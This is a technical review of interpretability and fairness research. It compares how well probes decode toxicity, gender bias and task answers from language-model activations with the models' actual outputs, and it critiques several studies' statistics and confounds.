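Probe scores peak in the first third of the layers, then decline through the middle and last thirds. The results also become less repeatable in later layers. Layers 1 and 23 have similar average scores, but the standard deviation across the 20 probes is 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

The Forward probes improve more slowly and need six layers to pass 0.60. Before the first layer, the vector at each output token depends only on that token, and attention then adds information from the prompt layer by layer. If Forward probes relied only on toxic words in the continuation, they should do about as well at the start. The delay is fairly good evidence that information about the prompt's toxicity moves into the activations of the output.

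An earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Andrew Lee and co-authors, 2024), placed toxicity in the upper layers by translating activations into the vocabulary tokens they favour. Waldis and colleagues suggest that the lower layers compute information about toxicity and the upper layers turn it into words, losing some of it in the process. If so, the two results are compatible, since a probe can detect toxicity at a layer where the activations don't yet favour any toxic word.

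We would also expect a peak in the early layers if the probes mostly detect offensive words, which even an untrained network represents distinctly. Waldis and colleagues ran two checks on their probes. First, they shuffled the toxicity scores among the texts and found that probes trained on the shuffled scores did far worse. But no probe can predict shuffled scores for whole texts, so even a probe that had only learned a list of swear words would pass this check. The second check used description length and showed the same early peak. Neither check measures how close to 0.83 a probe would get on an untrained copy of the model.

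### Differences between attributes

General toxicity is among the easiest attributes to decode, and threat is among the hardest. Identity attack is easiest to decode at layer 7, and sexually explicit text at a lower layer. Waldis and colleagues relate these differences in difficulty and layer to word sensitivity, since a model needs several layers to combine words into a threat but almost none to represent a swear word.

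The six base models' outputs differ by attribute in a similar way. The table's last column is the correlation, among toxic prompts only, between a prompt's toxicity and that of its worst continuation.

| Attribute | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | Correlation with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Profanity | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
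| Insult | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Identity attack | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Threat | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

According to Waldis and colleagues, models write more toxic text and copy more of the prompt's toxicity when the attribute depends on single words. The three word-sensitive attributes have the three highest EMT values on toxic prompts, which supports the claim about toxic text. The evidence for copying is weaker, because profanity and threat are at opposite ends of the word-sensitivity scale but have nearly the same correlation with the prompt (0.26 and 0.25).

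### Base and instruction-tuned models

The comparison between models covers six pairs, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The study's total of more than 20 models also includes six OLMo training checkpoints and four models for a detoxification case study. The figures below are EMT on toxic prompts, averaged over the six attributes.

| Pair | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, told to complete the text |
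|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The last column comes from a separate check of prompt wording. Five of the six base models are within 0.01 of one another in toxicity. The sixth, OLMo, is slightly less toxic, which Waldis and colleagues attribute to its filtered training data. The tuned models are all less toxic than the base models and differ much more among themselves.

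On non-toxic prompts, the average EMT was 0.25 for base models and 0.09 for tuned ones. Tuning also changed the correlation between prompt and output toxicity. Among toxic prompts, it fell from 0.29 to 0.11, so a very toxic prompt led to little more toxicity than a moderately toxic one. Among non-toxic prompts, it rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

Tuning raised the activation probes' scores for prompt toxicity and lowered their scores for output toxicity. The changes were largest in the Forward and Backward set-ups and in the upper layers. They were also larger for threat and insult than for attributes that depend on single words. Waldis and colleagues infer that tuning mainly affects the layers that represent context.

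They also found that Llama 2 encodes toxicity less strongly than Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with more variable scores, and they attribute this to its smaller training set of 2 trillion tokens. OLMo encodes toxicity strongly and consistently, which they attribute to the quality of its data. But OLMo's training set had only 2.5 trillion tokens, so size alone can't explain both results. With so few base models, almost any property of the training data could fit the pattern.

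### Stock phrases, prompt wording and precision

Tuned models often write stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant", which could lower their toxicity scores without changing how they continue a text. To test this, Waldis and colleagues listed the most frequent five-word sequences in the tuned models' outputs and removed the outputs that contained them, working down the list. The remaining outputs were slightly more toxic than the full set but still less toxic than those of base models.

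This suggests that stock phrases explain only a small part of the difference. If the toxicity measure was EMT, though, the test is weaker than it looks, because removing outputs can never raise the maximum for a prompt. The average could then rise only if some prompts lost all their outputs and dropped out of the calculation. For prompts that lost only some of their outputs, the tuned model's maximum would come from fewer than 25, which makes it look less toxic compared with a base model that keeps all of its outputs. A fairer test would randomly discard the same number of the base model's outputs for each prompt. A search for frequent phrases would also miss refusals in unusual words.

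To test the effect of prompt wording, Waldis and colleagues told the six tuned models to complete a given text "without explanation" and varied the instruction. They list four versions, but two are identical as printed. Changing the wording changed EMT by up to 0.09, for insults from Llama 3.1, while probe scores changed by about 0.001 in the Input set-up and 0.02 in the Output set-up. They conclude that activations are more stable than behaviour. The Input probes are stable partly because the text to be completed is the same in every version. The Output probes are applied to different texts each time, and their scores varied more.

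The difference between this check and the main results is larger than the differences between wordings. The last column of the table above averages the per-attribute results in the March 2025 version of the paper by Waldis and colleagues. Five of the six tuned models are more toxic in this check than in the main results. OLMo 2's EMT rises from 0.36 to 0.53, which moves it from the middle of the group to the most toxic. The increase may occur because an instruction to complete the text without explanation discourages refusals. Whatever the reason, a tuned model's EMT depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the prompt.

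Numerical precision matters much less. Researchers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller graphics card. For the base model OLMo, half precision and four-bit precision changed the EMT of every attribute by at most 0.01, and the probe scores barely changed. The method can therefore be used with less memory, although Waldis and colleagues tested the effect of precision only on this model.

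### Two correlations with opposite signs

At each layer, Waldis and colleagues correlate probe scores with EMT across the six attributes. The correlation peaks at 0.81 for Input probes, 0.77 for Forward and Output probes, and 0.69 for Backward probes. Base models' outputs therefore score higher on attributes that are easier to decode.

Across models, the probe score averaged over attributes correlates with EMT. On toxic prompts, the correlation reaches −0.89 for Forward probes and 0.71 for Backward probes, so less toxic models encode more about the toxicity of the prompt and less about the toxicity of the output.

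There is no contradiction, because the data points are attributes in one case and models in the other. Here is an invented example with two models and three attributes.

| Attribute | Model A, probe | Model A, EMT | Model B, probe | Model B, EMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Insult | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Profanity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

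Within each model, EMT rises with the probe score from threat to profanity, with a correlation of exactly 1. But model B has higher probe scores and a lower EMT than model A. Both patterns can hold because what makes profanity easier to decode than threat may not be what distinguishes the two models.

Word sensitivity could produce the correlation across attributes. A swear word in the prompt is easy for a probe to find and may also be easy for a model to repeat. The correlation could also come from the average score Perspective gives the prompts for each attribute. Across the six attributes, these averages correlate with EMT at 0.71 on toxic prompts and 0.93 on non-toxic prompts. Attributes with low averages probably also have lower probe scores because of range restriction. The classifier's scale could therefore produce much of the 0.81 correlation without any link between encoding and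 behaviour.

The sample is also tiny. If each attribute counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98. The real uncertainty is larger, because general toxicity, profanity and insult overlap heavily and because 0.81 is the highest of the values from many layers.

Both correlations are across models, not individual prompts. Waldis and colleagues interpret them to mean that models are less toxic "when they know more about input toxicity", which sounds like a claim about what happens inside a model as it responds to a prompt. To test that claim, one could give a single model a set of equally toxic prompts and check whether it writes milder text after the prompts whose toxicity the probe recovers more accurately. The text after those prompts could be milder, more toxic or no different, whatever the correlation across models.

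### Instruction tuning as an alternative explanation

Instruction-tuned models write less toxic text than base models, and their activations encode prompt toxicity more strongly. These two differences alone would produce a negative correlation between output toxicity and encoding strength across a set of models that contains both kinds. This raises the question of how well EMT can be predicted just from whether a model is instruction-tuned.

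Let the label be 0 for the six base models and 1 for the six tuned ones. When the two groups are the same size, the correlation between such a label and any other quantity is

r = (m₁ − m₀) / 2s

where m₁ and m₀ are the group averages and s is the standard deviation of all 12 values. From the main results on toxic prompts, m₁ = 0.328, m₀ = 0.618 and s = 0.155, so

r = (0.328 − 0.618) / 0.309 = −0.94

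Whether a model is base or tuned predicts EMT slightly better than the best probe score, whose correlation with EMT reached −0.89. This label accounts for 88% of the variance in EMT, differences among the tuned models for another 11%, and differences among the base models for less than 1%. On non-toxic prompts, all six base models have an EMT of 0.25 and the tuned ones range from 0.07 to 0.09, so the label's correlation with EMT is −0.998.

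This matters only if the −0.89 comes from all 12 models together, which the paper implies but never states. In the part that compares models, Waldis and colleagues first list base and tuned versions of six models, then correlate encoding with toxicity "across different LMs". They give no separate figure for base or tuned models.

If the −0.89 pools the two groups, the partial correlation shows how much of it would remain with tuning held constant. The partial correlation depends on how closely the label follows the Forward probe scores, which the paper does not list for each model, so the table covers several possibilities.

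| Correlation of the label with the probe score | Correlation of the probe score with EMT, tuning held constant |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.94 |
| 0.80 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.42 |

The three correlations are consistent with one another only if the value in the first column is between 0.68 and 0.99. At the low end of this range, models with stronger encoding are less toxic even within each group. At 0.95, the relationship between encoding and toxicity comes entirely from tuning, and above that, stronger encoding goes with more toxicity within the groups. The published figures aren't enough to determine which of these is true, but the 12 missing probe scores could be.

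The paper's results for individual base models are mixed. OLMo has strong encoding and the lowest EMT of the six, as the claim predicts. Llama 2 has weaker encoding than Llama 3 but the same EMT of 0.63. Among the tuned models, Llama 2 is the least toxic, with an EMT of 0.21 compared with 0.38 for Llama 3. If the tuned Llama 2 also encodes toxicity less strongly than the tuned Llama 3, that is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

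Tuning alone may not explain the negative correlation across models. If it did, one might expect the correlation to be strongest for threat and insult, whose encoding changed the most with tuning, but it was strongest for word-sensitive attributes such as profanity. This is weak evidence, however, because a correlation depends on how consistent a difference is as well as on its size.

Refusals could also explain why Forward probe scores and EMT move in opposite directions. Suppose a tuned model politely refuses to continue toxic prompts but continues harmless ones. A Forward probe could then estimate the prompt's toxicity just by distinguishing refusals from continuations, and EMT would be low because refusals are harmless. The polite answers would then cause the stronger encoding, rather than the reverse. Removing refusals before training the Forward probes would test this.

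Range restriction could explain the positive correlation for Backward probes. The toxicity scores of a tuned model's outputs probably vary less, so models with low EMT would have low Backward scores even if their activations had not changed.

Waldis and colleagues do not discuss whether tuning explains the correlation. They come closest in their limitations, where they acknowledge that probing is observational and point to an experiment in which they skipped layers of a model. On their project page, they say this experiment shows that the correlation across models has "a causal component". But they ran it only on the base version of OLMo, so it can't show why tuned models differ from base ones.

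The label's advantage also depends on prompt wording. Replacing the tuned models' main EMT values with those from the check of prompt wording weakens the label's correlation from −0.94 to −0.76. The gap between the two groups narrows, although the most toxic tuned model (0.53) stays below the least toxic base model (0.58), and Llama 2 becomes an outlier among the tuned models. This calculation mixes two kinds of prompt, since the base models did not get the instruction. Still, it suggests that repeating the whole analysis with such instructions would be a better test, because the tuned models' toxicity would vary more.

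With only 12 models, even a correct analysis would be imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.89 would run from −0.97 to −0.65, but closely related models such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are not independent. Among the six tuned models alone, a correlation would need an absolute value above 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Newer models

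By October 2026, every model in the paper was almost two years old or older. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and OLMo 2, the newest model in the comparison, dates from November 2024. The paper appeared in a journal in April 2026, more than a year after its submission. The main comparison includes no Qwen or Gemma models, and a brief search found no replications on models from 2025 or 2026.

More recent work does support the finding about outputs. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of four models, including Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1, and found that the tuned versions wrote less toxic text. On toxic prompts, the probability of a toxic response was above 98% for the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1.

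How much tuning helps depends on the prompts, however. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four tuned models with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech that is often implicit. Between 34% and 40% of the responses were toxic, including 39.5% for Llama 3.1 and 37.1% for Qwen 2.5. These are shares of responses, not EMT scores, so they can't be compared with the figures of Waldis and colleagues, but they show that tuned models are not reliably harmless. With prompts like these, the gap between base and tuned models might be smaller, which would make the label a weaker predictor.

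The closest later study of activations is *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, which covers five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, none newer than Llama 3.2. It compares activations without training probes, by averaging a layer's activations across 2,500 toxic texts and across 2,500 neutral ones, then summing the absolute differences between the two averages. In Qwen 2.5, the largest differences were in the feed-forward networks of layers 1 to 5, with some in the last layers. Another method, based on how strongly toxic and neutral texts affect the gradients at each layer, pointed to early layers in TinyLlama but to layers 19 to 23 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

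The results for Qwen and TinyLlama resemble the early peak that Waldis and colleagues found, but the result for Llama 3.2 does not. But the two methods measure different things. A sum of absolute differences grows with the size of a layer's activations, and Qwen 2.5 has some extremely large ones, so a layer can rank high without making toxicity any easier to decode. The study also doesn't correlate its layer scores with output toxicity across models, so it doesn't test the −0.89 correlation.

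## Social bias in representations and in decisions

Several years before the toxicity study, researchers studying social bias were already comparing what models encode with what they do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no consistent correlation. Later studies found strong correlations under narrower conditions, mostly when both measurements concerned the same stereotype and the same texts.

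An intrinsic measure of bias uses only a model's representations or its preferences between words. An extrinsic measure checks whether a system's decisions in some task differ between groups of people.

### Matching the stereotype

Goldfarb-Tarrant and co-authors worked with static word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word t, it compares t's vector with those of male and female words:

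s(t) = average cos(t, male words) − average cos(t, female words)

The cosine between two word vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each word, s is its average cosine with male words minus its average cosine with female words. The WEAT score is the sum of s over one set of words, such as stereotypically male jobs, minus the sum over another, such as stereotypically female jobs. Suppose "physician" has an average cosine of 0.5 with male words and 0.3 with female words, while "secretary" has 0.2 and 0.5. Then s is 0.2 for "physician" and −0.3 for "secretary", and the WEAT score for this pair is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.

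One of the extrinsic measures was WinoBias, which tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. The sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" fits a gender stereotype, and the same sentence with "she" goes against it. The bias score is the system's performance on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its performance on sentences that go against it.

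In one study, researchers made embeddings with reduced or exaggerated bias, then used them to train pronoun-resolution systems and hate-speech detectors. The embeddings' bias scores on WEAT usually did not correlate with the bias of either type of system.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two measures had mostly concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT word list links men with mathematics and women with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. They took new word lists from the test data and repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as before. The table gives ranges of rank correlations for two kinds of embedding.

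| Task | Words used for WEAT | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Jobs and pronouns from WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| WinoBias | Standard lists (career, mathematics, science) | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | Words from the tweets | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | Words from the tweets | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

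Another intrinsic measure, which trains a small classifier on the word vectors, had moderate correlations with WinoBias (0.56 to 0.67).

The contrast between the first two rows overstates the effect of the word lists, because Katô and Miyao also altered the embeddings differently for each row. For the first row, they strengthened or weakened the link between jobs and gender, which directly affects both WEAT and WinoBias. For the second, they altered links such as the one between mathematics and gender, so the WinoBias scores may hardly have varied. The correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that both measures respond to the same deliberate change, but not whether WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text. A WEAT score of zero also doesn't mean that a system is unbiased, since a performance gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias remained at that score.

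For hate speech, correlations were weak even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that the task is too different from the word test. WinoBias directly tests which job goes with a pronoun, whereas the presence of a hateful word does not determine whether a tweet is hate speech, just as an identity term does not make a comment toxic.

Bias in the embedding may still be weakly linked to bias in the detector. If an embedding associates a group with hateful words, the detector should flag more of that group's tweets, which would raise recall and lower precision for the group. All eight WEAT correlations with precision and recall have the predicted sign. But the eight tests are not independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, and only one correlation was significant at the 5% level.

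### What a classification layer can hide

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied the question in activations rather than word embeddings. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. A classification layer on top of the network turned its activations into a prediction. They debiased some versions of the training data, either by dropping biographies ("subsampled") or repeating them ("oversampled") so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, or by removing first names and gendered words ("scrubbed").

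For their intrinsic measure, they use Voita and Titov's description length to quantify how easily a probe can learn a person's gender from the activations. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. In the earlier invented example, where sending 1,000 labels took 307 bits for model A and 402 for model B, compression would be 3.3 and 2.5.

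One of the extrinsic measures takes the share of women in each occupation whom the classifier recognized correctly, subtracts the same share for men, and correlates the difference with the percentage of women in the occupation. A value near 1 means that the classifier recognizes women best in mostly female jobs and men best in mostly male ones.

| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
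|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked by far the most effective, although gender remained nearly as easy to decode as before. When Orgad and colleagues froze the network and retrained only the classification layer on the original data, the subsampled model's bias rose from 0.32 to 0.70, almost the original model's level. They call this superficial debiasing. The classification layer had learned not to use information that was still in the activations, and a new layer could use it again.

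Clearer evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained only a classification layer on subsampled data and got a bias of 0.15. The pretrained network was unchanged, so its activations can't have become less biased.

The debiasing looks less superficial when extrinsic bias is measured by sufficiency, which compares the true occupations of women and men who receive the same prediction, with 0 meaning no difference. Training a new layer on biased data restored another kind of bias, but it raised the subsampled model's bias by this measure only from 1.22 to 1.32, compared with 9.70 for the original model.

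Retraining also made the two kinds of measure correlate more strongly. The r² between compression and sufficiency rose from 0.202 to 0.567, and r² increased for eight of the nine extrinsic measures. This is partly a result of the method, because after retraining the extrinsic measure also comes from a simple classifier fitted to frozen activations, which makes it more like a probe.

In pronoun resolution, compression already correlated strongly with the WinoBias performance gap before retraining (r² = 0.82), and the r² fell to 0.71 after retraining. A version of WEAT adapted to activations did much worse than the gender probe in both tasks. In occupation prediction, its r² never exceeded 0.08, possibly because it uses general word lists instead of texts from the task.

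### The same models, probed on other texts

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, tested how much the probe's data matters. They kept the occupation models and their extrinsic scores but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies. The r² between compression and sufficiency fell from 0.567 to 0.025. The nine r² values ranged from 0.046 to 0.567 with biographies, but none exceeded 0.030 with WinoBias.

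The switch in datasets probably changed the property being probed as well as the texts. In the biographies, the probe predicts the gender of the person described. In the earlier paper's WinoBias experiments, it predicts whether a job is stereotypically male or female. If Orgad and Belinkov used the same labels, their result reflects changes in both the data and the property, and we can't tell from it which change matters more.

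There are also fewer independent data points than trained models, because Orgad and colleagues trained ten copies on each of four kinds of training data. The four averages alone give an r² of 0.64 between compression and sufficiency, so the published 0.567 mostly reflects differences among the four kinds of training data. Adding a fifth debiasing method could change that value considerably.

### Associations in current models

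*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes how, with large language models, researchers extended the word "intrinsic" from representations to the probabilities a model assigns to words, and later to any test run before fine-tuning. But word probabilities are outputs, so an "intrinsic" score for a current model may not measure its activations at all.

Their own comparison uses only model outputs. They gave seven instruction-tuned models three short artificial tests of gender stereotypes about jobs, then had them write bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for language learners. The model that was least biased on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results from the three writing tasks were also largely inconsistent with one another, so part of the problem is treating bias as a single property.

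*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compares 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts. Five of its six measures use the models' answers: accuracy, a bias score, the distribution of answers, the distance between distributions, and how often tuning replaces a biased answer with "unknown". The sixth, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses activations.

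The bias score comes from multiple-choice questions and runs from −100 (always against the stereotype) to 100 (always with it). Ambiguous questions give too little information to choose an answer, so the right answer is "unknown", while clear questions have a definite answer. The main results include CKA for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

| Pair | CKA between base and tuned | Bias score, ambiguous | Bias score, clear |
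|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.991 | 5.45 → 4.30 | 7.50 → 6.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.973 | −4.78 → −0.66 | −8.72 → −2.10 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 1.81 → 2.05 | 0.69 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 6.83 → −2.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 4.36 → 0.15 | 6.12 → −0.17 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches models to abstain and leaves their representations largely intact. High CKA is poor evidence that the representations are largely intact, because removing a gender stereotype from the activations could barely change the score.

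The table doesn't settle whether CKA tracks behaviour either. Across the five pairs, the correlation between CKA and the size of the change in bias is 0.19 on ambiguous questions and −0.84 on clear ones. We would expect a negative correlation if pairs with less similar activations also behaved less similarly, but with only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the −0.84 runs from −0.99 to 0.16.

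Their evidence from outputs is more convincing. On another set of questions, which offered two answers and no "unknown" option, several tuned models that had seemed neutral showed stereotyped preferences, especially small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4o mini often abstained on the ambiguous questions but favoured women when it had to choose. A model that abstains can therefore still have a preference, much as the subsampled classifier could hide information about gender.

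### From association to decision

A preference that appears under forced choice may have no effect on a realistic decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, preprint, August 2026) tests this with Chilean surnames, some of them associated with the upper class. It covers eight models from seven families: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano.

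To measure how strongly each model associates surnames with social status, the experimenter gave it only a surname and had it divide 100 probability points among status levels. Upper-class surnames received more high-status points than common ones, from 6 more for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 more for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also received more than rare surnames with no upper-class association in all eight models, so rarity does not explain the result.

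In the test of decisions, the models scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with different surnames but identical evidence. For five models, the score difference between upper-class and common surnames was reliably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The largest difference, for Llama 4 Maverick, was 0.095.

Across models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.59 to 0.79. That correlation uses raw score points, and models used the scoring scale very differently. With the published standardized effects, it is −0.19. Nearly all the decision effects are close to zero, so the association had little to predict. The result is good evidence that a strong association need not affect a decision based on clear evidence, but weak evidence about tasks in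 which surnames do matter. The experimenter skipped the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the budget had run out.

Both measures in this study are model outputs, including the "latent association", which is a set of numbers that the model writes on request. The study therefore does not test whether activations would predict the decisions better.

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the associations instead of correlating them. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as possible answers. Their intrinsic measure is the gap between the two answers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

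gap = |p(stereotyped answer) − p(other answer)|

Training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised the probability of the other answer and penalized any difference between the two. Another penalty kept the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones. The difference penalty was essential for the smaller models. Standard unlearning, which lacks this penalty, completely reversed Gemma's stereotype and left a gap of 1.00. With the penalty, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.06 for Llama, from 0.61 to 0.09 for Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.03 for Phi.

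The experimenters then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal data. In one set-up, they trained a logistic regression on the frozen model's activations, and in the other, they fine-tuned the model itself as a classifier. Of the 54 differences they report between women and men, 47 shrank after unlearning. Six of the seven exceptions are in the credit dataset, which is small.

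The improvements were often slight. In predictions made from Llama's activations, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 0.302 to 0.299, although the gap in answer probabilities had fallen by about 90%. Part of the income difference is in the data, so removing a stereotype from the model could not eliminate it entirely. The main comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of training on unrelated questions. Including one would show how much of the improvement comes from unlearning the stereotypes.

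The intrinsic measure here uses only output probabilities, but the logistic regressions give some evidence about activations. The personal data and the type of classifier stayed the same, so the changes in disparity must come from changes in the activations.

### When the two kinds of measure agree

Bias in representations and bias in decisions agreed most strongly in pronoun resolution, where the intrinsic measure covered the same jobs as the test and the decision depended directly on the link between a job and a gender. Matching the texts and the property seems necessary for strong agreement, but it was not enough for hate speech, where the decision also depends on many other factors. The systems being compared must also differ noticeably in their decisions, and the eight models in the surname study hardly differed.

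Whether the measures agree also depends on how the model turns its activations into a decision. A classification layer trained on balanced data, or a habit of answering "unknown", can make decisions look fair while the association remains available in the activations. Disagreement between the measures can then be a sign that the bias may return if someone retrains the classification layer or removes the option to answer "unknown".

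The high correlations all come from deliberately altered versions of one embedding or model. The two correlational comparisons across developers, by Lum and colleagues and Abdullah X, found no reliable agreement, but neither measured activations. To learn whether a gender probe can predict which model family makes fairer decisions, a researcher would have to probe each family on the texts used for the decisions and compare the families separately at each stage of tuning.

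## Probes that do better than the model's own answers

When a question has one right answer, a researcher can compare a probe with the model item by item. She trains the probe to predict the answer from the model's activations, asks the model the same question, and scores both. The probe–output gap is the difference:

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the model's own answers

Six papers from 2026 report gaps between how well probes do and how well the models' own answers do. The probe does better in most cases, and many of the gaps are large. Most of the papers conclude that models encode answers they don't express. Often a simpler explanation is that the probe learns from labelled examples, while the model usually gets none.

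### One gap, request by request

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied what a system that can call external tools must do to fulfill a user's request. Each request has three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A classification counts as correct only if all three labels are right. The probes predict the labels from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In a separate run, the model itself classified the same 920 requests, given definitions of the labels and four examples.

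For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 593 | 272 | 865 |
| Probe wrong | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| Total | 626 | 294 | 920 |

The probe is right on 94.0% of the requests and the model on 68.0%, a gap of 26.0 percentage points. Requests that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap, so it equals (272 − 33) / 920, where 272 is the number of requests only the probe gets right and 33 is the number only the model gets right.

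The two accuracies alone explain why the 272 far outnumber the 33, an imbalance that Choo and colleagues stress. If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, we would expect about 276 and 37 requests in those two cells. The imbalance is therefore no extra evidence that the model knows the answers it gets wrong.

### Differences between families and sizes

Probes scored almost the same in all four families that Choo and colleagues tested, while the models' answers varied. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found the same pattern in geometry. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, they described technical drawings to eight models as lists of shapes with their coordinates and asked how two of the shapes were related (parallel, tangent, unconstrained and so on). The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight possible answers.

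| Model | Requests, probe | Requests, answers | Geometry, probe | Geometry, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.940 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.141 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.925 | 0.543 | 0.714 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.925 | 0.597 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | 0.709 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.948 | 0.695 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | – | – | 0.716 | 0.129 |

Mistral has the largest gap in both studies (0.38 and 0.69). Among models of similar size, probes recover about as much from each one, so the gap mostly depends on how well the model answers. Within Qwen2.5, the geometry gap was 0.59 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.63 at 1.5 billion, 0.60 at 3 billion and 0.45 at 7 billion.

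Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, found a steadier decline with size. They recorded the names that fill 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures. The probe predicts the culture of a name that appears in a sentence, while the model is given the culture and the role and has to produce the name. The table covers five of the families, from the smallest model to the largest. The last column comes from a second test, in which the model picked the name from ten options.

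| Family | Probe | Free answers | Gap | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.74 |
| Phi 4, 3.8B to 14B | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 4, 2B to 31B | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.41 → 0.95 |

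The gap shrinks with model size in every family but never comes close to zero. For the largest Gemma, the paper gives two scores for free answers, 0.43 and 0.36. With the lower score, Gemma's gap barely changes with size. Gemma has the smallest gaps partly because its probes do badly, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model expresses what it encodes.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found that the probe's advantage over the model's own answers did not decline with model size. Its 80 yes-or-no questions ask about cause and effect in imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probe accuracy was at least 0.97, while answer accuracy was between 0.35 and 0.53.

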